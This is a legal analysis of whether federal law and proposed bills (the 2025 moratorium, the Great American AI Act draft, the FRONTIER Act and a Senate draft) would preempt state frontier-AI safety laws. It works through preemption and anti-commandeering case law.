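*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is a leading case on impossibility. Diana Levine, who lived in Vermont, received an anti-nausea drug by a method that risked putting it into an artery. The drug caused gangrene, and she lost her right forearm. She sued Wyeth, the manufacturer, because the label did not warn strongly enough against the method. Wyeth argued that it could not change a label the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. But an FDA regulation let manufacturers strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, and Wyeth could not show that the agency would have refused. Levine won because Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law.

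Two years later the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs, in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Federal law required generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label, so they could not add a warning on their own. Both groups of patients had sued over a failure to warn, and the same federal drug statute applied to both, but a patient's right to sue could depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

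Obstacle preemption is less predictable. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for omitting the airbag. The federal car-safety statute barred state safety standards that differed from the federal ones, but a savings clause preserved liability under common law, the law judges develop through their decisions. The Court held that, because of the savings clause, the express ban did not cover lawsuits like Geier's. But a court can still find implied preemption when a statute has an express preemption clause, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

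The Court found a conflict between state and federal law by five votes to four. When Honda built the car, the Department of Transportation was deliberately letting manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices, and was phasing in the requirement gradually. It wanted to learn which devices worked best, hold down costs and avoid a public backlash. A state duty to install airbags would have taken that choice away from manufacturers.

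*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) involved the same statute and a later version of the same regulation. Thanh Williamson died in a minivan whose inner rear seat had only a lap belt, and her family argued that it should have had a lap-and-shoulder belt. The regulation again let manufacturers choose between the two, but this time the justices unanimously let the suit proceed. The department had not required shoulder belts in those seats mainly because it doubted they were worth the cost, and it was not trying to keep both kinds in use.

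Wyeth also argued that the state requirement was an obstacle to federal law because the FDA's approval set a ceiling as well as a floor. The Court rejected this argument, partly because Congress had preempted state requirements for medical devices in 1976 but had never done so for prescription drugs. The FDA had endorsed Wyeth's position in 2006 without first letting the public comment, and the Court gave the agency's view no weight.

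The three cases depend more on why federal regulators left a company with a choice than on the words of the statutes. If a federal agency let AI developers decide whether to publish a safety framework because it wanted to compare different approaches, a state duty to publish would resemble the duty preempted in *Geier*. If the agency merely thought mandatory publication too expensive, the state could rely on *Williamson*. Judges have to infer these motives from old regulatory documents, which is a large part of why Thomas has rejected obstacle preemption since *Wyeth*. He thinks it lets courts override state law based on purposes Congress never enacted.

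### The presumption against preemption

Since 1947 the Supreme Court has often assumed that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers, such as protecting health and safety, unless doing so is its "clear and manifest purpose". The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) describes this presumption as where courts begin.

The presumption against preemption is now in doubt. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court refused to apply it because the federal statute had an express preemption clause. Lower courts have disagreed about how far that refusal extends, and the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2026) complained of the confusion in its *Durnell* brief. The justices did not resolve it in *Hencely*, *Montgomery* or *Durnell*. None of the majority opinions mentions the presumption, although states or injured people won two of the three cases.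 In his *Hencely* dissent, Alito wrote that the presumption does not apply in areas the Constitution reserves to the federal government.

After *Hencely*, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, grouped Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh as favouring broad preemption, and Thomas and Gorsuch as more sceptical. The votes in *Durnell* two months later did not follow that grouping, as Thomas voted for preemption and Gorsuch against it. The wording of the particular statute seems to matter more to the current Court than any general leaning for or against the states. A state defending an AI safety law should still invoke the presumption against preemption, but it would be unwise to depend on it.

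### Why tort claims often survive

Even when a federal statute overrides a state's regulations on a subject, victims can sometimes still sue under state tort law. One reason is the wording of the clauses that expressly override state law. A federal boating statute barred states from enforcing a "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from federal rules. When a motorboat's propeller killed Jeanne Sprietsma, her husband sued the manufacturer for not fitting a guard. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit in 2002. It read the phrase as covering legislation but not common law, which fit the statute's savings clause preserving common-law liability.

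Courts also hesitate to conclude that Congress left injured people with no remedy without saying so. A year after declaring nuclear safety a federal field, the Court held that federal law did not bar a $10 million punitive award against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker, Karen Silkwood. Oklahoma could not have written safety rules for the plant, yet its juries could punish the operator for running it recklessly. The distinction is hard to defend in economic terms, since a large enough verdict changes a company's behaviour as surely as a regulation does, but the Court accepted this tension because it believed Congress had accepted it.

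Tort claims lose this advantage when Congress bars state "requirements", as Durnell's did. A federal AI statute that barred state "laws and regulations" about frontier model safety would displace the test law but might still let a family sue over a death that a model had caused. A statute that barred state "requirements" could block both the test law and the family's suit.

### The test law under current federal statutes

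No federal statute in force expressly preempts the test law. The closest is probably section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which displaces inconsistent state laws. But section 230 protects online services from being sued as the publisher of other people's content, while the test law penalises a developer for failing to publish its own safety framework or report its own incidents.

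The impossibility argument also fails, with small exceptions, because a developer can publish a framework and send reports to a state without breaking any general federal rule. It can also send a separate report to a federal agency if another law requires one. But if a model had produced secret information about nuclear weapons, for example, federal secrecy law could prevent the developer from including it in a report to state officials. Federal law would then override the state reporting duty for that information only.

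An obstacle argument would have to rest on a purpose that Congress has enacted. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 aims to promote American leadership in AI by coordinating and funding research, and nothing in it suggests that developers should be exempt from state reporting duties. The current administration wants fewer state rules, but the Court held in *Garcia* that the priorities and preferences of federal officials do not preempt state law.

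The most ambitious claim is that Congress already occupies the field of AI. It requires showing either that federal statutes thoroughly regulate the safety of frontier models or that the federal interest is so dominant that states have no role. The first argument is unavailable for now because, as the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* points out, Congress has enacted no comprehensive framework for AI. Existing statutes cover parts of the subject, such as chip exports and intimate deepfakes, but together they do not amount to anything like the federal system for nuclear licensing.

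Congress's recent behaviour also counts against the claim that federal law already occupies the field of AI regulation. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) examines the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. A moratorium would have been largely unnecessary if the claim were true. However, courts give rejected bills little weight, so this is supporting evidence at most.

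The second route, through national security, is stronger. According to Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the federal government is likely to argue that California's computing threshold intrudes on federal control of national security and industrial policy. *Hencely* is a serious problem for that argument. If the power to wage war does not by itself displace a lawsuit about an attack on a military base, a general interest in AI competition with China should not displace a duty to publish a safety document. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) likewise predicts that the administration's preemption theories will face significant obstacles in court.

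An older case supports the federal side. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with agreements the President had made with Germany and other countries. That was also a disclosure law, and no federal statute had displaced it. The precedent would become relevant if the President made an international agreement on how governments should oversee frontier AI.

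In a case pending before the Supreme Court, Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies under state law for the local costs of climate change. The companies argue that federal law leaves no room for such suits. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026) reported that eight justices heard the case on October 5. A majority appeared sceptical of Boulder's position, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026). A broad ruling for the companies might strengthen the argument that some national and global problems lie beyond state law. A ruling based on the federal Clean Air Act would help AI developers much less, because they have no comparable statute to cite.

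Congress could require a federal agency to approve each developer's safety framework and bar state requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Under *Durnell*, a state could then no longer demand that an approved framework cover an extra risk. The state might still enforce a duty to publish the approved framework, but requiring a separate incident report to a state office could well count as an additional requirement.

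## Whether Congress can ban state AI laws without regulating AI itself

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without passing federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed the ban before the bill became law, so no court has decided whether Congress had the power to impose it. The answer depends mainly on how judges read a 2018 Supreme Court decision about sports betting.

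### The ten-year moratorium

The ban, usually called the moratorium, was part of President Trump's budget bill. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Section 43201 of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly with AI. It also barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban covered only models and systems "entered into interstate commerce", a phrase the House added shortly before the vote.

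The definitions were broad. An automated decision system could be any computation based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. Goodman (2025) pointed out in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* that this might include a city's method of choosing which buildings to inspect first.

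The House made two exceptions:

- A state could enforce a law that met three conditions together. Its main purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as licensing. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI unless federal law did so, or unless a general law treated comparable software the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.
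- A state could enforce any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty.

A general consumer protection law could not qualify for the first exception just by treating AI like other software, because its main purpose also had to be helping AI. To keep enforcing such a law against AI companies, a state would have had to argue that the law did not "regulate" AI at all.

Goodman traces the idea to the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who had proposed pausing state regulation while the federal government learned about the technology. She says his version would have let states require transparency. The House listed "documentation" among the requirements states could not impose.

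### The Senate vote and the defense bill

The Senate was using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions extraneous to the budget. So its June 5 text made the ban a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted the rewritten provision, according to Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation*. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, thought the wording probably put the program's entire $42.5 billion at risk, although the bill added only a small fraction of that amount.

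Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise that cut the ban to five years. It would have let states enforce general laws that affected AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Blackburn soon turned against the compromise because she feared it would let large technology companies keep exploiting children and artists. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed deleting the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on July 1, and Trump signed the act without the moratorium three days later.

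In November, House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promoted it, and Trump urged Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal a "poison pill". Congress passed the defense bill without it. The idea has returned in narrower form, as a three-year ban in the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, calls the draft the latest attempt at federal preemption.

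### The anti-commandeering rule

The Constitution does not give Congress the power to issue orders to state governments, and the Tenth Amendment leaves powers it does not list to the states or the people. The Supreme Court derived the anti-commandeering rule from these two points. Under that rule, Congress may not order states to pass laws, keep them or refrain from passing them.

The Court first struck down a federal statute on this ground in *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress wanted states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste produced within their borders. In some circumstances, a state had to either regulate the waste as Congress instructed or become its legal owner. The Court held that Congress could impose neither option. Congress could regulate the companies that produced the waste, but it could not make a state legislature do so.

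*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from state legislatures to state and local officials. A federal gun law required local police to run background checks on handgun buyers. The Court held that Congress could not require state and local officers to help run a federal program, even if the work was routine.

Congress can still give states a choice. In 1981 the Court upheld a coal-mining statute that let each state either run the federal program or leave it to federal regulators. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that Congress may also let a state regulate an activity only if the state follows federal standards. A moratorium would fit neither arrangement because it offers states no federal program to run or standards to follow.

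### The sports-betting case

Both *New York* and *Printz* concerned orders to do something. The moratorium would have prohibited states from doing something, and the Supreme Court first directly addressed that kind of order in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018).

In 1992 Congress made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" betting on sports. The statute let the Attorney General and the sports leagues sue to enforce it, but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. To revive Atlantic City's struggling casinos, New Jersey legalised sports betting there and at racetracks in 2012. The leagues sued and won. Two years later the state instead repealed its bans on sports betting by adults at those places. The leagues sued again, arguing that even a repeal "authorized" gambling, and the lower courts agreed.

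The Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey, with seven justices agreeing that Congress had commandeered the states. The leagues had argued that Congress may forbid a state to pass a law even if it may not force a state to pass one. Justice Samuel Alito called that distinction "empty". He wrote that the federal law worked as if Congress had put federal officers in state legislatures to stop members voting for bills it disliked. Such a power is close to the veto that Madison wanted and the Convention rejected.

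The federal government also defended the statute as ordinary preemption. The Court answered that a valid preemption provision must meet two requirements:

1. It must use a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause is not such a power, because it only settles which law wins when two conflict.
2. It must be best read as regulating private actors, by restricting what they do or by giving them rights.

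The sports-betting provision failed the second requirement because it neither gave anyone a federal right to run a betting business nor prohibited anyone from running one.

The opinion then discussed a statute that looks much like the AI moratorium. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of air fares and provided that no state could "enact or enforce" any law relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. The Court acknowledged that this sounded like an order to the states, but treated it as preemption because it read the provision as giving airlines a federal right to do business "subject only to certain (federal) constraints".

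### Two readings of a bare ban

The test law would meet the first requirement with little trouble. Farlow, a law student at Vanderbilt, argues in the post *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”* that the Commerce Clause clearly lets Congress impose a moratorium. Goodman doubts this for purely local uses, such as a Tennessee company selling educational software to Tennessee schools. Her example is less persuasive given the Court's broad reading of the commerce power, and frontier developers sell their models nationwide. The harder question is whether a ban without accompanying federal rules regulates private actors.

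Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argues that the House moratorium clearly did not give private parties a federal right. The House text did not mention private conduct, and no federal framework governed private AI development. The Airline Deregulation Act, by contrast, was part of an extensive federal system for regulating airlines. Stopping a state from enforcing a law always leaves someone freer. If that side effect counted as a federal right, the article argues, Congress could turn any order to a state into valid preemption, and the anti-commandeering rule would have no effect.

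Hung adds that the moratorium would have blocked state laws even where they did not conflict with any federal law. This objection is weaker, because express preemption does not require a practical conflict. The airline act displaces state laws on fares even though the federal government no longer sets fares.

Riggs, a law student at Yale, thinks a moratorium would be bad policy but constitutional. In *Moratoria After Murphy*, he reads a preemption clause as a right to be free of certain kinds of state law. An airline, for example, has a right not to be subject to state laws about fares, routes and services, but a state can still hold it to its contracts and enforce laws against prostitution on board. On this reading, an AI company could have a right not to be subject to state laws about AI.

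Riggs also argues that Congress can displace state law without regulating the industry itself. He concedes that Congress usually does regulate it, but says the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal rules were too limited. Suppose Congress set labelling rules for drugs, barred states from setting their own, and later repealed only the federal rules. The repeal would give the states no new orders, so Riggs sees no reason why it should turn a valid clause into commandeering. Conversely, adding rules for private actors does not make an order to a state constitutional. The sports-betting statute also restricted private betting operators who relied on state law, and the Court still struck it down.

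Riggs also argues, less convincingly, that Congress must be able to do by statute what the dormant Commerce Clause does on its own. Under that doctrine, courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate trade, even when Congress has passed nothing. In 1959, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring an unusual type of mudflap on trucks. But courts strike down only laws that discriminate or burden trade too heavily, while the moratorium would also have blocked state AI laws that do neither.

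The sports-betting statute is a good answer to Just Security's concern that any order to a state could be rewritten as a private right. That statute made states keep their restrictions, and it would be strange to call that a right for casinos. A ban on state restrictions frees companies from duties, so it is natural to describe it as a right the companies hold. Under Riggs's reading, the anti-commandeering rule would therefore still block some federal laws, although it would seldom stop Congress from deregulating a national industry. Australia's High Court has faced a similar question, which a later section covers.

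### The House text and the Internet Tax Freedom Act

The House text supported arguments on both sides. Its main sentence closely followed the airline act, which helps Riggs. The text barred states only from enforcing their AI laws, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* stressed, so a legislature could still pass one. Alito's image of federal officers in the legislative chamber therefore fits less well, but *Printz* protects a state's executive as well as its legislature. One condition in the first exception required general laws to treat AI like comparable software, which resembles a right to equal treatment.

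But the airline act protects "air carriers", while the House moratorium did not say whom it protected. It covered laws about a technology, regardless of who made or used it. This omission matters most for a state's rules about its own conduct. Goodman mentions a Texas bill that would have required state agencies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. If Congress stopped Texas from enforcing that rule on its own agencies, it is hard to see which private company would be exercising a right. A court could well strike down the moratorium for laws like that one but uphold it for laws that regulate AI companies.

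Supporters of the moratorium compared it to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states and cities for three years from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Like the moratorium, the act is worded as a prohibition on states, and Congress did not replace the banned taxes with federal ones. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court applied the act to strike down a state tax law that treated online advertising worse than print or broadcast advertising.

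On Just Security's reading, the tax act is also constitutionally doubtful, but Riggs reads it as giving internet companies and their customers a right to be free of certain taxes. Goodman accepts that the act may not survive *Murphy*. She also thinks it is a poor precedent for the moratorium, because it initially applied for only a short time and covered a well-defined kind of law. Those differences matter much less under the anti-commandeering rule than they do for policy, because the rule forbids even brief and narrow orders to the states.

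The tax act shows that Congress has long assumed it can ban state rules without replacing them, but not that the assumption is correct, since the Illinois decision came five years before *Murphy*. Riggs's argument seems somewhat stronger for laws that regulate private companies, because under *Murphy*, judges must look past the phrasing of a preemption clause. But the Supreme Court has never upheld a ban this broad with so little federal regulation behind it, and a judge could reasonably rule the other way.

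### Redrafting one sentence

Congress could reduce the risk by changing who the sentence is about. Here is the House's sentence in shortened form, followed by a redraft:

- For ten years, no state may enforce any law regulating AI models.
- For ten years, every company has the right to develop and sell AI models free of any state law regulating them.

Both sentences would displace nearly the same laws. The original instructs the states, and a court has to infer from that instruction that companies gain a right. The redraft gives companies the right directly, and the states lose power only because federal law is supreme. Riggs suggests a similar provision that would make everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a chosen date.

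Just Security accepts that Congress can regulate private action by creating an explicit right to engage in an activity, so the redraft should meet its main objection. But the article also says the rule is "more than a drafting exercise", and a sceptical judge might call the redraft a disguised order. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the redraft closely matches the Court's description of the airline act.

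If changing one sentence is enough to satisfy the anti-commandeering rule, the rule gives states little protection against a Congress that drafts carefully. It might still affect how members vote. One of the Court's reasons for the rule is to make clear to voters which government is responsible for a policy, and a senator may find it harder to vote for a company's right to ignore state safety laws than for a "temporary pause".

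### The test law under both versions

Suppose the House text had become law and a frontier developer refused to publish the safety framework the test law requires. If the state sued for a civil penalty, the developer would cite the moratorium as a defense. Neither exception would help the state, because the test law requires documents from AI developers alone, its purpose is not to speed up the use of AI, and its penalties are civil. The state would therefore have to argue that the moratorium commandeered it. If the court agreed, the developer would owe the penalty and both duties would remain enforceable. Otherwise, the state could not enforce either duty until 2035.

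The state could then try to use the exception for criminal penalties. If it made hiding a serious incident a crime, it could prosecute under the House text, even though the moratorium would have blocked a fine for failing to report the same incident. Under the redraft, the company would also be exempt from the criminal provision, unless Congress added an exception.

The two versions would also have different effects after the ten years end. The House text barred enforcement during the moratorium but did not cancel the duties. In 2035, a state might argue that it could seek penalties for reports a developer had failed to send in 2030, if the deadline for suing had not passed. The redraft would defeat that claim, because the developer would have had a federal right to ignore the duty in 2030.

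The effect of Riggs's version would depend on the date Congress chose. If the immunity covered only state laws passed after January 1, 2026, California could keep enforcing SB 53, a 2025 law, but Illinois could not collect civil penalties under its 2026 act, even though both laws cover many of the same companies.

Under the Senate's broadband version, a state that declined the money could have enforced the test law in full. A state that accepted it would have had to stop enforcing both duties, even under Blackburn's compromise, which protected only general laws. Whether Congress could put that much broadband money at risk depends on the limits on grant conditions, which a later section explains.

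## What the federal AI bills of 2026 would override

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a trade in which Congress would regulate frontier developers and the states would give up some of their own power to do so. The White House and a group of senators have worked on versions of the same trade. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. Both House texts would probably displace most of the test law, but they differ in what else they would displace and for how long.

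### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single federal AI rulebook. The request does not itself change the law, according to a law firm's alert, Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the administration wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard instead. The administration also says states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

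States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could also still zone AI infrastructure and decide how their own police and schools use AI. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, called preemption a give-and-take that needs exceptions, such as for child safety and state purchasing, according to Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*.

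The framework contains two tests for which state laws to override. Under an "undue burdens" test, judges would have to decide how much burden is too much, and a disclosure law that is easy to follow might survive. A ban on state regulation of AI development would override the same law no matter how easy it was to follow. The first House draft used the ban.

### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. The 269-page draft also covers workforce training, cybersecurity and advance notice of layoffs caused by AI. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, its preemption clause would bar states for three years from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. Because states could not "continue in effect"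 such laws, the clause would also cover those they have already passed.

The clause has three exceptions:

- laws of general applicability
- powers that the act itself gives to the states
- laws on what happens after deployment, including the distribution, offering and use of AI products

Lori Trahan's office (2026) listed the affected state laws in two groups. The act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would "preempt" two other California laws: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which deals with watermarks on AI-made content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft makes no such distinction, and states could enforce none of these laws. "Federalize" seems to mean only that Congress would replace the state law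 with something similar.

The draft would replace the state safety laws with similar federal rules. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would have to report critical safety incidents. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties. The draft goes beyond California's law by requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether their precautions were adequate. It omits New York's requirement that large developers file ownership and business information with a state office.

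LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The group wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors' next version moved some way toward both, but it also removed the time limit.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same sponsors introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the broader June framework. The table compares the duties in the draft, as reported by the Future of Privacy Forum and Roll Call, with those in the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

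| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside review | Licensed verifier, every six months | Yearly audit; for the largest companies, also a licensed verifier at least every six months |
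| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking these duties | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| End of the override | After three years | None |

The "largest companies" are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Department of Commerce would set minimum standards for every framework, while California leaves those choices to the companies.

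The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The override, in Section 9 of the bill, drops the word "development" and instead lists three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could not adopt or enforce requirements on those subjects that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. They would keep generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws that protect minors, and control over their own purchase and use of AI systems.

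The bill does not define "new", and the word's meaning could determine how much of SB 53 California can still enforce. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the federal act, SB 53 would stay in force. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, California could keep only the duties that match. The second reading seems more likely. Section 9 would stop states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors' summary promises uniform standards that avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But a court could reasonably disagree, and Congress could settle the question by adding a date.

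Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework, and the Department of Commerce would have 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system. On the broader reading of "new", California could lose its framework rule up to a year before the federal one began.

Another gap, which could last longer, is that Section 9 protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, while only large developers must publish a framework. Federal law would not require a framework from a start-up that trained a frontier model after spending $900 million, and no state could require one either. The department could not close this gap, because it may raise the size thresholds but not lower them.

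Section 9 is narrower than the June clause in other ways. A state law that only prohibits something is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. California's governor has recommended giving the state powers to order shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. If California enacted them, the June clause would probably block the cap, because a cap regulates how a company develops models. Section 9 does not clearly cover either power. To block a state shutdown order under Section 9, a developer would have to argue that the order obstructed the Secretary's emergency power. The bill supports that argument only modestly, because it makes the emergency procedure the exclusive route for federal officials but does not mention states.

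SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive too, since Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their staff. The June draft had its own whistleblower rules, but the July bill has none.

### The Senate draft

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

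The bill would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. It would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Reuters did not explain which state laws the bill would override, what exceptions it would make or when the override would end. The senators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

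A duty of care would go further than the test law, which requires only documents and reports. Unlike either House text, it would also raise the question of whether someone harmed by a model could sue the developer for breaching the federal duty. If they could not, and the override covered state negligence law, victims could have fewer rights than they do now.

### Where development ends and use begins

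The June draft depends on a distinction between developing a model and using it. Four state laws show where that distinction is clear or unclear.

The test law's framework rule regulates development, because it applies only to frontier developers and largely concerns what they do before release. The incident-reporting rule is harder to classify. If thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model, a duty to report the theft looks like regulation of development. If a released model carries out a cyberattack for a customer, the state could argue that its rule concerns use. A court might therefore let the state require a report of the cyberattack but not of the theft. That argument would fail under the FRONTIER Act, which lists incident reporting by name, so the state would have to rely on the word "new".

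A state ban on making or sharing AI-generated nude images of real people without their consent would survive the June clause, because it punishes what someone does with a finished model. A state could probably also require the company that runs an image app to refuse requests for such images, since that regulates how the company offers its product. But the clause would override a state law that ordered developers to remove nude photographs from their training data, because that law regulates development. It is harder to say whether the clause would override a rule that concerns the finished product but that a company can obey only by retraining the model. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same problem for chatbot laws that would require changes to a model's training or testing before release.

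A state that forbids employers to use AI hiring tools that discriminate is regulating use, but if it also requires a tool's maker to test the underlying model for bias before selling it, that requirement probably regulates development. The state might try to avoid preemption by instead forbidding employers to use any tool whose maker had not published a bias test. The employer would then carry the legal duty, although only the maker could run the test.

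The Supreme Court rejected a similar manoeuvre in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. The state could still lose under the June draft, but it would have a better case because the draft expressly preserves laws on the use of AI products.

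The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these disputes because its override covers catastrophic risk, which it defines much as California does. Rules about nude images and biased hiring do not address such risks, so Section 9 would leave even the training-data and bias-testing rules in place.

An ordinary negligence claim should survive both texts. Suppose a model gives a patient dangerous advice about a drug, and the family argues that a careful developer would have tested for that mistake. The claim concerns development, but negligence law applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI. If the state legislature ordered developers to run the same test, the June clause would block the order. The state could not fine a company for skipping the test, but a jury could order it to pay damages after someone was hurt, as under federal nuclear law.

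A different section of the FRONTIER Act would still bar suits against licensed verification organisations over catastrophic harm from the models they assess, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that later caused a disaster, the victims could sue the developer but not the verifier.

### The case for one national rule

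The sponsors argue that a growing number of state laws will slow American companies down. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, proponents also expect consistent national standards to better support innovation.

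Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed an early version of the moratorium and has long made a similar argument about the cost of conflicting state rules. The Business Software Alliance shares that concern, and OpenAI wants mandatory national requirements, but the industry does not agree on the terms. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the June draft.

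The argument that state laws create a burdensome patchwork is fairly weak against the current frontier safety laws. There are only three, and they share most of their definitions. A developer can write one framework that satisfies all three and send incident reports by the shortest deadline. The heaviest duties fall on large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The costs would rise if states began requiring different audits, as Illinois has started to do.

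The argument becomes much stronger if states control the models themselves. A company can send the same document to three states, but it cannot both train a model and obey an order to stop. One state's order could also deprive people everywhere of a model, although only that state's voters chose the officials who issued it. These problems support the White House's view that AI development is a national matter. Oddly, the FRONTIER Act clearly displaces state disclosure rules, where conflicts are easiest to manage, but may leave states free to order shutdowns.

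### The case for state rules

Safety groups reply that preemption would stop the governments that have acted. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. He argued that state lawmakers have held technology companies to account for two decades while Congress stalled. The draft supports part of his case, because its safety duties closely follow laws in California, New York and Illinois that Congress could not have copied if it had preempted state AI laws in 2024.

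In May 2025, forty state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the moratorium because it would leave people unprotected against harms that states already knew about. The House proposals partly address this concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could receive incident reports and sue for federal penalties, but state legislatures could not strengthen the rules being enforced, and a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

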